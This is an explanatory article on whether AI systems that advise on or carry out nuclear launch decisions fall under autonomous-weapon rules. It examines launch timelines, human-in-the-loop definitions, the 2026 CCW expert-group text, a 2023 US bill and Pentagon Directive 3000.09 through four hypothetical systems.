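# Whether AI systems that advise on or make nuclear launch decisions fall under autonomous-weapon rules

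## How a nuclear launch is decided and where AI could enter

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Diplomats use the term lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), and states have discussed them in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and some other arms. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the order. Military writers often add "communications" to the name and shorten it to NC3. Artificial intelligence is entering both fields, and experts dispute whether rules on autonomous weapons cover the software in nuclear command.

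Most of this software does not attack anything and may only warn or advise. Even a program that ordered a launch would probably send missiles to targets that people chose years earlier, so whether it "selects and attacks" anything depends on how one interprets those words.

A rule that covers an AI system can forbid it, limit it, or require a state to check that it is lawful before fielding it. Where no rule applies, each of the nine nuclear-armed states decides for itself and can reverse that decision later. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025), all nine are investing in military AI, partly to make decisions faster.

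### The launch sequence, minute by minute

This section uses the United States as its example because it publishes more about its nuclear command than any other state. Only the president can order nuclear use. The command system has more than 250 components, according to *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026). It must meet an "always/never" requirement, which means the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise.

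A president who wanted to strike first could deliberate for days, but would have only minutes to respond to an incoming attack. A missile from the opposite side of the planet takes about 30 minutes to reach US territory, and one from a submarine stationed nearby takes about 15, according to Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, gave the most detailed public account of the later steps.

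Detection comes first. A ballistic missile's engines burn for four to seven minutes and give off a hot plume. In the disarmament group Global Zero's (2020) timeline of a Russian attack, a US infrared satellite detects this plume one minute after launch. The satellite immediately relays the data to several warning centres, including those at the Pentagon and at Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces. Ground radars in places such as Alaska and Greenland pick up the missile later, in mid-flight.

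Then officers have to assess whether the attack is real. The United States wants warning from more than one independent kind of sensor, a requirement called "dual phenomenology". The sensors are typically a satellite that detects heat and a radar that tracks an object. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, thinks a satellite alarm alone might be enough to wake the president. How long assessment takes depends on the case, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, treats it as one of the steps that use up most of the half hour.

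To review the options, the president joins an emergency conference by secure line. A military aide carries the "football", a satchel containing the war plans and a one-page summary of the main choices. The head of Strategic Command explains the options and their consequences. In some high-threat situations, this briefing may last as little as 30 seconds. Blair adds that in exercises and real incidents, the conference often failed to reach key advisers in time, and sometimes none of them joined.

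The time left for the decision itself is under 10 minutes according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), six or less in the worst cases according to Blair, and two or three at best according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The estimates differ partly because the *Primer*'s includes taking in the information and reviewing the options, while the Initiative's covers only weighing alternatives.

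The president then authenticates the choice with a code from a card known as the "biscuit", which takes a few seconds. The Pentagon war room needs a couple of minutes to format and transmit the order. The order is shorter than a tweet and contains the war plan, the start time, an unlock code and a second code that the crews compare with one in their safe. Minuteman crews can finish their checklist in just over a minute. Blair estimates that as many as 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order, and that submarines on alert could fire about 15 minutes after it. Nobody can recall the missiles after launch, and an order to stop would almost certainly reach the crews too late.

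If the silo missiles need five minutes to launch after the order, a 30-minute attack leaves about 25 minutes for everything up to the order, and a 15-minute attack leaves about 10. The missiles also need time to climb clear, which shortens both windows slightly. A 1975 RAND estimate, in papers released by the National Security Archive (2019), was about seven minutes from decision to high altitude.

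These deadlines apply to only part of the force. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study for the Pentagon that Congress had requested, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) point out that silo missiles cannot move, whereas submarines at sea are very hard to find and bombers can take off. A president could therefore absorb an attack and respond later. In their account, a president moves back and forth between assessing the situation and comparing responses, rather than following fixed steps toward launch, and launch is not the default.

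Blair disagrees, at least about practice. He describes officers working through checklists towards an answer that everyone expects, and presidents under pressure to authorise retaliation before the first warhead lands. He cites exercises and the testimony of General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces. Blair wanted the silo missiles abolished and the Pentagon study recommended keeping the option of prompt launch, so both sides had a policy to defend. Their claims are compatible, because the procedure can leave a president free to wait even when the people involved and the shortage of time create pressure to launch. Under that pressure, the content of the warning and the order in which the options are listed would matter a lot.

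Command structures and decision times differ in other states. In China, a nuclear order would most likely pass from the Central Military Commission straight to the launch units, according to a US-commissioned report that Saalman (2026) cites in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*. A retired Chinese rocket-force officer has said his country's reaction time is "within a few minutes", though China pledges never to use nuclear weapons first. India makes the same pledge, but it and Pakistan are neighbours, so they have far less time to react. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, report a Pakistani adviser's claim that during the fighting of May 2025 his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead.

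### What AI does in the sequence, and what people only suppose it does

The evidence for AI in the detection and assessment steps is mostly of plans. Hays describes a future US network in which AI would combine data from many radars and satellites, assign them tracking tasks and reduce false alarms. One obstacle is that nobody has settled how to certify a shifting mix of sensors joined by machine learning. Today's warning satellites have passed a formal process meant to rule out ambiguity or error in the nuclear chain. China is building a layered network of early-warning radars and satellites, but outside analysts are only inferring that AI will speed up the network's analysis. Su and colleagues write that AI has "not yet been directly associated" with efforts to build a launch-on-warning capability, the ability to fire before enemy warheads land. They add that numerous nuclear-armed states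 have explored using AI in early warning.

An official statement of intent covers the options and decision steps. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", under human authority. Cotton named no particular tool in the passage that Hays quotes. He also said there was still a gap to bridge before AI enters the nuclear systems architecture. His description could include software that ranks nuclear strike options for a president, but it isn't evidence that anyone has built such software.

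US Air Force and Space Force officers told The War Zone that AI could also help orders reach their destination quickly and securely (*How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*).

More uses of AI are listed for the missiles and aircraft at the end of the sequence than for the earlier stages, but the sourcing is weaker. Saalman links AI to guidance and manoeuvre in China's DF-26 missile and hypersonic glide vehicles, and to autonomy in the CJ-10, a cruise missile that can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. On the US side, she lists AI-piloted test aircraft that could fly in support of nuclear platforms. Much of this information comes from technical journals, industry and the press, because the governments say little.

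The strongest evidence of AI use concerns routine work outside the launch sequence. Saalman's survey of official and unofficial US reports covers diagnostics, bomber maintenance, management of the warhead stockpile and the use of OpenAI models at the national laboratories. The SIPRI Yearbook for 2026, as summarised by the Pakistani newspaper The News (2026), likewise says experts believe AI in nuclear command is limited to support functions such as maintenance and monitoring. The public record could easily lag behind practice, because the US rules for certifying nuclear command systems are classified and most other nuclear states publish far less than the United States does.

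### Where the human stands, and four example systems

Debates about military AI usually describe the human as *in*, *on* or *out of* the "loop". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* defines all three, taking the first definition from the Pentagon's 2012 wording. A human is in the loop when the weapon needs an operator to select and authorise each specific target before it attacks. A human on the loop supervises the machine and can stop it, but the machine does not need permission to act. A human is out of the loop when the machine runs without either check.

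States use the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely. General Cotton promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions. The officers who spoke to The War Zone wanted humans in "or at least on" the loop, which is a weaker standard because it would allow a machine that fires unless someone stops it. Su and colleagues find that governments agree on keeping human control of nuclear decisions but have not yet defined which actions that control covers.

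Four imaginary systems make the question concrete. None is a description of a real program.

| System | What it does | Step in the sequence | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Classifies missile warnings, for example as an attack, a test or a false alarm | Assessment | Officers judge the classification, and a leader decides |
| B | Ranks response options for a leader | Options | The leader chooses and gives the order |
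| C | Launches automatically at pre-planned targets once set conditions are met | Decision through release | People choose the targets and conditions beforehand and switch the system on |
| D | Steers itself as a nuclear-armed vehicle and may choose its target | After release | People launch it and, in the simpler version, choose the target |

A and B are decision-support systems, which give people information or recommendations but apply no force themselves. Both leave a human in the loop under the Pentagon's definition. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI further up the chain may give leaders false confidence in what they think they know, even though they still make the final choice.

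C is an automatic launch system. Once its conditions are met, the human is out of the loop, and there is no crew that could refuse to launch. A version of C could run on a few sensors and ordinary code, without any AI. UNODA, the UN disarmament office, explains that a weapon can act autonomously on a simple trigger, as landmines have done for decades.

D covers two cases. If people choose the target and the vehicle only finds its own way there, the vehicle resembles a very capable cruise missile. If the vehicle chooses the target, it matches the definition of an autonomous weapon system almost word for word, even though a president may have authorised its launch.

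### What counts as a rule

"Rule" can mean several things here, and they bind to different degrees. A treaty binds the states that join it. Customary international law grows out of what states do in the belief that the law requires it, and it binds all states except those that persistently objected while it was forming. Domestic law binds a government at home. The nearest US example is section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, in which Congress stated a policy, weaker than a ban, that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decision.

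National policy, such as the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, lasts until a government replaces it. A political pledge is a public promise without legal force, like the one Presidents Biden and Xi made in November 2024 to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Cortino and Murphy conclude that no legal framework currently requires the nuclear-armed states to keep a human in the loop.

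There is also no treaty specific to autonomous weapons. The Geneva expert group, the CCW body that negotiates on them by consensus, is working on a text under a mandate that runs to November 2026. For now, there are five competing positions on AI in nuclear launch decisions: that launch software falls outside autonomous-weapon rules, that an automatic launch system is an autonomous weapon, that the rules should also cover machine advice, that nuclear launch needs its own rule on human control, and that national policy is enough.

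## The view that launch software is outside autonomous-weapon rules

One view is that autonomous-weapon rules do not cover launch software, because a program that classifies warnings or ranks options is not a weapon. The best evidence for this view is a text that states negotiated in Geneva for three years. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026 (UNODA document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3). Paragraph 25 describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system. Delegates call this description a "working characterisation" because they have not agreed on a legal definition.

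Pakistan's delegate explained that paragraph 25 only defines which systems are under discussion and that the prohibitions and restrictions come elsewhere in the text, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of the group's morning session on 31 August. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, likewise treats the paragraph as the foundation for every later provision. The later provisions therefore do not apply to a system that falls outside paragraph 25.

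### How states arrived at the wording

Under the draft that states brought to their September 2025 session, a system could qualify as an autonomous weapon by either identifying or selecting a target, as long as it also engaged the target. Delegations disagreed over the place of "identify" in this list. The Chair of the Group of Governmental Experts, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed a revised description during the week, according to *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025), a report for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. On the last day, delegates discussed further wording from the ICRC on the functions that matter most. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists three successive papers by the Chair, from 3, 4 and 5 September.

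The argument over one word mattered because a system has to perform every function on the list to fit the description. If a system must identify, select and engage, a weapon whose operator does the identifying falls outside the description. Norway told the group in August 2026 that accepting identification as a requirement, rather than an alternative, had been "a big concession". Norway accepted the change because a new sentence made clear that a system still counts when a person sets the parameters of its target.

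The 18 December 2025 draft of the *Rolling text* (2025) by the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS described a LAWS as "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" that had to be able to perform all three functions "without intervention by a human operator". Acheson (2026) noted in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the word "functionally" was new and that "operator" had replaced "user".

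The December wording had changed by June 2026. In the version that the legal scholar Sari (2026) quotes, "functionally integrated" applied only to the technological components, and the human was described as "a human operating the system". On 31 August the Chair replaced "functionally integrated" with the plainer "that operate together" and added a reference to lethal force, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of that afternoon. When he circulated a new draft of the whole report on 3 September, he asked delegates to leave paragraph 25 alone because his team was "still doing some thinking" about it, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of that day.

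On the last evening, a few hours before the group adopted the report, the Chair put paragraph 25 on the screen and read out the understandings behind it. By then "can" had become "is capable of", according to the United Nations transcript, an unofficial record produced by speech-recognition software. His remarks confirm a few phrases of the paragraph as it stood then. The other phrases quoted here come from earlier drafts, and states could have changed them before adoption.

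### Systems A and B, clause by clause

The phrase **"functionally integrated combination"**, or its successor "that operate together", is the part of the description most likely to cover launch software. Russia wanted the description to cover systems whose parts sit in separate units, and it named target selection and command and control as examples. France also read the text as covering components in different places. In the afternoon session, Mexico called the phrase crucial because a system need not be physically integrated. A nuclear force's satellite, warning software, command post and missile may be thousands of kilometres apart, yet they operate together. On that reading, A and B could be components of one weapon system.

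Other states resisted such a broad reading. Israel objected that weapon systems rely on a lot of outside information that is not part of them, and that the phrase could cover it. The United States wanted the wording to require that the system as a whole, rather than its individual components, identifies, selects and engages targets. The most relevant comment came from Australia, whose delegate says in the United Nations transcript that the text does not aim to capture decision-support systems that provide information to a LAWS. The group did not formally adopt Australia's understanding. The Chair thought his new wording, "that operate together", meant the same as the old phrase, so his edit did not settle who was right.

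Even under the broad reading, A and B are only parts of a combination. The argument for including them must still show that the whole combination meets the remaining conditions, which is difficult to show.

**"One or more weapons."** Neither A nor B contains a weapon, so they could meet this condition only as parts of a combination that includes the missiles. India's delegate said that technological components are not weapons in themselves and have more peaceful uses than military ones. He was worried about civilian technology, but the same distinction separates a warning classifier from the missile it might help to launch. The Chair's addition of "lethal force" would sharpen the distinction. Australia understood the addition to mean that the weapon system must be capable of using lethal force, and A and B cannot use any force.

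**"Identify, select, and engage."** A identifies a hot plume as a missile or a radar track as a false alarm. If officers believe its warning, the leader may order an attack on targets in the enemy's country rather than on the incoming missile, and A has not identified any of those targets. A missile-defence system would be different, because it might identify an incoming missile, select it as a target and fire an interceptor at it.

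B comes closer to the description. Each nuclear option includes a set of targets, so software that ranks one option first has taken a step towards selecting its targets. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari treats the capacity to select a target without human intervention as the core of the definition. B lacks that capacity as long as the leader really chooses, but people disagree about how real that choice is when a machine has ranked the options. Even if B did select targets, it would not engage them. Italy understood the clause to require autonomy in all three functions. According to the United Nations transcript, France said that systems with autonomy in only one part of the process fall outside the text.

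With A or B in use, the warning officers, the leader and the launch crews must all still act before a missile leaves. A president does not obviously "operate" a nuclear force, but the launch crews do, so the system does not meet the June wording "without intervention by a human operator."

The drafts set no minimum for how long or how carefully that human must think, so a president who approves B's first option after a 30-second briefing has intervened just as much, for the purposes of this clause, as one who deliberates for a day. Cuba wanted paragraph 25 to mention meaningful human control throughout a system's life, from design to attack, but the Chair's revision that afternoon did not adopt this.

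The paragraph also explicitly excludes a system when the personnel planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. The Chair explained on 4 September that those people must determine the group themselves, for example by choosing a particular military formation. If they name only a category and the system picks objects within it, the exclusion does not apply. A leader who chooses from B's list picks a plan with particular targets in it, so the exclusion gives another reason to place B outside the description.

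Brazil thought this exclusion was too broad because it covered weapons that can search for a chosen target for hours or days, during which conditions may change. It proposed that people also be required to determine the time and circumstances of the attack. The Chair's draft of 31 August added "the moment of engagement" for this reason. The addition does not affect B, since the leader decides when to act, but it could matter for C, which would launch at pre-planned targets at a moment that no person chooses.

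Paragraph 25 covers only systems that have all of these features, and A and B each lack more than one. The negotiated text describes systems that can carry out an attack, so states would have to describe influence on an attack to include A and B.

### The limit to conventional weapons

A second, broader argument for this view is that the talks take place under a convention on conventional weapons, so nuclear weapons fall outside it however autonomous their launch systems are. This argument would exclude all four example systems, including C and D.

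The Convention's full title refers to "certain conventional weapons" that may cause excessive injury or have indiscriminate effects. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that its existing protocols cover arms of that kind, including blinding lasers. Article 8 allows parties to propose additional protocols on other categories of conventional weapons. No article defines "conventional", but diplomats normally use the word to distinguish these arms from nuclear, chemical and biological ones.

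The drafters also wrote a limit into the description itself. The December draft opened with the words "Within the scope of the application of the CCW", in square brackets, which in such drafts usually mark language that states have not yet accepted. Those words were still there on 31 August 2026, when South Africa and the United States each read out the sentence that began with them. A week after the session, the Chair presented the adopted report and spoke of a characterisation "within the framework of the CCW", according to the United Nations transcript of the committee that prepared the Review Conference. His phrase suggests that some form of the limit remained, although he may only have meant that the talks took place under the Convention.

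More than two dozen national delegations spoke on the morning of 31 August, and none of them mentioned nuclear weapons. The speakers included eight of the nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan and Israel. China reminded the group that the CCW was the framework for its discussion, but China was arguing about conventional weapons that international law already regulates.

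The delegates' silence about nuclear weapons on one morning is weak evidence. They may have thought it obvious that the rules excluded nuclear weapons, or the question may not have occurred to them. Still, it's hard to believe that eight nuclear-armed states would have said nothing if they thought they were negotiating rules for their own launch systems. Russia's request that the text cover command and control in separate units also makes more sense if Russia assumed the text applied only to conventional weapons.

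A weakness of the scope argument is that it depends on where states hold the talks. It gives no reason to think that a machine that launches nuclear missiles differs in kind from one that launches conventional missiles. If states moved the talks to the UN General Assembly, they could keep the description of a LAWS and drop the reference to the CCW.

The limit would also be awkward to apply to equipment with both conventional and nuclear roles. If a dual-capable cruise missile such as China's CJ-10 chose its own targets, the description would fit it when it carried a conventional warhead but not a nuclear one, even though the software was the same. A version of B could also rank conventional and nuclear responses in a single list, but B would fall outside the rules anyway because it only advises. D, however, might move in and out of the rules when a crew changed its warhead.

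The clause-by-clause argument excludes A and B because of what those systems do, so it would hold in any forum that used similar wording. For C and D, the view relies much more on the scope argument, which depends on the word "conventional".

### Capability and future changes

The strongest reply concerns the difference between a system's purpose and what it can do. China, India and Israel wanted the text to refer to systems "designed to" carry out the listed functions or to kill. Switzerland warned that this would shift attention to a system's stated purpose. Norway added that design intent is "a very fickle thing to prove", according to the United Nations transcript.

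In his statement of 4 September, the Chair told delegates that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing," according to the United Nations transcript. He said the description does not depend on a system's primary function or the purpose for which someone designed it, and that the group had considered proposals to make it depend on these but had not adopted them. When he invited comments, only Türkiye spoke, and it did not dispute his reading. The statement isn't binding, but a later reader of paragraph 25 would have good reason to follow it.

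A government therefore could not exempt its launch software from the rules simply by calling it "decision support". Suppose engineers gave B a second function that would send the top-ranked option to the launch crews' equipment and fire the missiles if the leader did not respond within five minutes, but the military kept this function switched off. The government could call B an adviser under a test of purpose, but under a test of capability, B and the missiles together could select and engage targets without a human, at least if disabled functions count. The Chair's statement does not deal with disabled functions, so states could argue about them at length.

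A and B, as described in section one, have no such function, so the reply does not apply to them. It does mean that their owners would have to show that the software has no link through which it could start an attack. An outsider would find that hard to check, because governments keep the details of their nuclear command systems secret.

Another reply is that the description can change. The December draft already allowed for "the potential modification of this characterization" and for the exclusion of certain types of systems. By 31 August delegates were describing a broader clause, which Pakistan and Sweden both understood to allow systems to be added as well as excluded. Cameroon valued the clause because technology might change how autonomous these weapons are. States that wanted to add launch software could cite the clause and argue that the September text was only a start.

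The clause leaves room for later changes, but under the consensus rule any one of the Convention's 128 parties, including any nuclear-armed party, can block them, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* notes. Norway preferred a broad description from the beginning for this reason, warning that "once a ceiling has been set, it is hard to change". India worried instead that too broad a text would make the group lose sight of the main systems it wanted to regulate.

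Leaving A and B out also means that practical safeguards would not cover them. The December draft called for states to reduce automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and to provide understandable interfaces and training in what a system can and cannot do. These measures would help an officer who has a few minutes to judge A's classification. But the draft applied them only to LAWS, so a state that followed every line of it could still give its warning officers a confusing screen and no training. States are free to adopt such measures for nuclear command separately, as defenders of the view can point out, but nothing in the Geneva text would oblige them to.

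### A text that binds no one

Even if paragraph 25 covered launch software, it would not create new duties for states. France reminded the group on 3 September that the text "is not a treaty", and Portugal said the delegates were not developing new international law, according to the United Nations transcript.

Türkiye went further the next day, stating for the record that the agreed elements create no new obligations and that the word "must" in them refers only to duties a state already has. It added that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the Dutch foreign minister announced the outcome as a consensus of 128 states. The consensus was that broad partly because the text required little of the states that joined it.

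Austria was among the states that had wanted more. It complained afterwards that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. One deleted paragraph covered, among other things, the manufacture of autonomous weapons. The Chair had removed it because some states rejected the treaty-like word "shall", while the softer "should" risked weakening existing duties.

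The Convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, then gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to Anews. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating one immediately.

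The conference compromised on the verb "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate", as its president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The same article, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, names the United States and Russia as opponents of a binding agreement. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, adds Israel and reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. Seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had formally proposed negotiations before the conference began, according to the same report.

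Support was larger at the United Nations in New York. In October 2026 the First Committee, where all members of the General Assembly discuss disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. The ICRC described it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. That number isn't directly comparable with the 100 or so in Geneva, because the UN has 193 members and the Convention only 128 parties, and because a state can support negotiating "an instrument" without promising that it will be binding. The resolution isn't binding either, but it shows that most governments want to move faster than the Geneva rules of procedure allow. Those governments could take the subject to a forum that, unlike the Convention, isn't limited to conventional weapons.

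The United States and Russia, which hold the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, remain central to the talks in Geneva for now. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia said in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions on autonomous weapons and that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control. The expert group has until 2028 to produce something that Russia will accept. That might be guidance that each government applies as it sees fit, in which case a nuclear-armed state could keep using its launch software unchanged even if the guidance covered it.

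## The view that an automatic launch system is an autonomous weapon

Others, including the sponsors of a 2023 bill in the US Congress, hold that an automatic launch system is an autonomous weapon, whatever warhead its missiles carry. They base this on what the system can do once someone has switched it on.

If engineers connected launch software to missiles so that it could fire them without human action, the software, links and missiles together would attack on their own, as an autonomous drone does. The software alone is no more a weapon than a radar or a telephone line is. The common definitions of an autonomous weapon do not mention warheads, so a nuclear warhead does not take the system outside them. Supporters of this functional argument can argue that the Geneva text is limited to conventional weapons because of the treaty under which states negotiated it, and that this limit has no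 bearing on whether the system is an autonomous weapon.

On this argument, C is an autonomous weapon, while A and B are not as long as a person has to act between their output and a launch. But if C takes its warnings from A, the classifier, A's output could start an attack by itself, so A would be part of the weapon. The same software would be only advisory if officers judged its warnings.

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, makes a similar distinction. He argues that the rules on weapons cover autonomous weapons because they apply force themselves. However, the systems he describes are smaller than a nuclear command network. They are deployed platforms that carry their own sensors and have far less computing power than a headquarters.

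C would not need AI to count as an autonomous weapon. UNODA lists mines among weapons with autonomous functions because of their simple triggers, and adds that a predefined sequence of actions, based on set parameters, can make a weapon autonomous. C would work the same way, since people would arm it and nobody would decide on the attack that followed.

The comparison with mines fails on the choice of target. A mine explodes under the person or vehicle that sets it off, so whatever triggers it is also its target. C would respond to an attack in one place by firing at targets elsewhere that people had listed beforehand. Mines therefore show that a simple trigger can make a weapon autonomous, but not that C selects its targets.

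### The 2023 bill

The functional argument entered law-making with the U.S. *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu, Ken Buck and Don Beyer introduced on 26 April 2023. It would have barred federal spending on using "an autonomous weapons system that is not subject to meaningful human control" to "launch a nuclear weapon" or to "select or engage targets for the purposes of launching a nuclear weapon". This wording treats the launch system as the autonomous weapon and the nuclear missile as what it fires.

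The bill took its definition of an autonomous weapons system from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, in whatever version was in force on the day the bill became law. The bill defined meaningful human control as human control over the selection and engagement of targets and over the "time, location, and manner of use". C would fail that test, because no person would control the time of launch. The operative section does not mention artificial intelligence, so the ban would have applied equally to a version of C that ran on ordinary code.

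The bill's operative text would have stopped the government from using such a system, but not from researching or building one. A separate, non-binding section stated Congress's view that AI should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. In its findings, the bill cited the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons as prohibiting indiscriminate attacks, but it did not discuss whether a convention on conventional weapons applies to nuclear ones. The passage it quoted concerns the "placement" of weapons and comes from the Convention's rules on mines.

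The bill also had a gap that its sponsors probably did not intend. Its human-control test applies only to autonomous weapons systems, and the Pentagon's definition requires such a system to select targets as well as engage them. If C only fires at targets that people selected, the ban might not cover it, even though C is the kind of machine the bill's title describes. The sponsors could reply that a ban on using an autonomous weapons system to "launch a nuclear weapon" makes little sense unless launch machinery can count as such a system.

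U.S. Senators Markey, Warren, Merkley and Sanders introduced a companion bill on 1 May 2023. Neither bill left committee. LegiScan shows the referral to committee as the last action on the House bill, and BillTrack50 lists the Senate bill as dead on 3 January 2025, the day the 118th Congress ended. By then Congress had passed the weaker policy statement in the 2025 defence act, which does not classify any launch system as an autonomous weapon.

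### The Pentagon's directive

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. It replaced a 2012 version. The Congressional Research Service (2026) was still using the directive's definitions in March 2026. Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes systems with a human "on the loop", meaning an operator who supervises the system and can override it.

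The directive exempts:

- cyber capabilities
- unarmed platforms
- unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand
- mines and unexploded ordnance
- autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

The last exemption covers A and B. Because US policy exempts mines, comparing C to mines does not help show that the policy covers C.

The directive's list of exemptions does not include nuclear weapons, and the directive does not name them anywhere else. It exempts mines and cyber tools by name and could have done the same for nuclear systems. The exemption for unguided munitions would cover a simple gravity bomb, but not a ballistic missile, which has a guidance system. As worded, the directive therefore applies to a nuclear launch system that meets the definition. The approvals it requires are "supplementary to the requirements in other applicable policies", which suggests that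 it would apply alongside the separate, partly classified rules for nuclear command, though officials might argue that those rules replace it.

Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. They check, among other things, that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that the design keeps the chance and consequences of failure low, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the procedure in cases of urgent military need.

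C would have trouble with several of these checks. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its commanders intended must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. But nobody can recall a ballistic missile, and C would not ask anyone before firing. Testers must also assess the weapon under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to defeat it, but they could only simulate a nuclear attack on the United States.

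C might never face this review, however, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. Certain supervised defences that intercept attacks on bases, ships or vehicles are also exempt, but C retaliates and does not intercept anything, so its owners could avoid the review only by classifying it as semi-autonomous. The three senior officials would then not have to approve it, but the standards for testing, legal review and human judgment would still apply. The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment".

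Outsiders might not learn which classification the Pentagon chose. In 2019, the Congressional Research Service found that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review under the 2012 directive, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons.

### Targets that people chose in advance

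The main problem for the functional argument is that the definitions depend on who selects the target, and people selected C's targets before anyone switched it on. In his Lieber Institute article on the June 2026 Geneva draft, Sari distinguishes autonomous weapons from "weapons that merely deliver force against a target a human has chosen in advance" and urges states to keep the clause that excludes the latter.

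In paragraph 25, that clause counts a choice of target by the people "planning" the attack. This helps C's owners, since planners can include staff officers who wrote a target list years earlier. But the clause also requires a "specific" target or group, which weakens their case if the list is at all open-ended. According to the United Nations transcript of the debate, a delegation that wanted a broad description thought adding "specific" might make the text more precise.

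In an explanation on 4 September 2026, the Chair distinguished a group that people have determined themselves from a mere category, and also ruled out "a set of potential targets", according to the United Nations transcript. Directive 3000.09 makes almost the same distinction, under which a "particular flotilla of enemy vessels" is a specific target group but a model of tank is not.

C's status therefore depends on the instruction its owners give it. The table applies the Chair's explanation to four possible instructions, leaving aside the limit to conventional weapons.

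| Instruction to C | What people determine | What C determines | Under paragraph 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire at these 60 silos, listed by coordinates | Every target | Whether and when to fire | Probably outside |
| Fire at whichever country attacked, using the list for that country | Every target on each list | Which list to use, and when | Probably inside |
| Fire at those bases on the list that still hold missiles | A set of potential targets | Which bases to attack, and when | Inside |
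| Fire at any mobile launcher that satellites find in this region | A class of targets | Which launchers to attack, and when | Inside |

The instruction with a separate target list for each country is the hardest to classify. Planners determined every list, which favours not classing C as an autonomous weapon. But C would still choose among the lists, and Sari's paper describes selection in its ordinary sense as choosing among alternatives by some set of criteria. If C's sensors identified the wrong country as the attacker, C would also pick the wrong targets, through no mistake by the planners.

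Because the Chair emphasizes capability, a fixed target list may not be enough to exclude C. If C's software could reassign missiles to other targets by itself, C could count as an autonomous weapon even with a fixed list of 60 silos. To keep C outside the Chair's description, its owners would have to keep the retargeting function separate from the automatic trigger.

With a truly fixed list, C determines only whether and when to fire. Deciding that there will be an attack is different from choosing its moment, although the directive seems to settle the matter in favour of C's owners by including "timing of when to fire" among the functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may perform by itself. A tank's fire-control computer may wait a fraction of a second until the gun is steady, but the crew has already decided to shoot. When C receives its list, nobody has decided to attack the 60 silos.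 The list records what the country would attack in a war that may never happen, and C would decide whether to launch that attack.

The directive's wording partly supports this reply. A weapon stays semi-autonomous only if an operator keeps control over the decision to select targets "for engagement", and an operator is someone who operates a platform or weapon system. A planner who chose a silo years ago and has since retired was arguably never C's operator. The officer who switches C on might be its operator, and arguably adopts the whole list by doing so. The Geneva clause leaves less room for this argument because it explicitly names planners.

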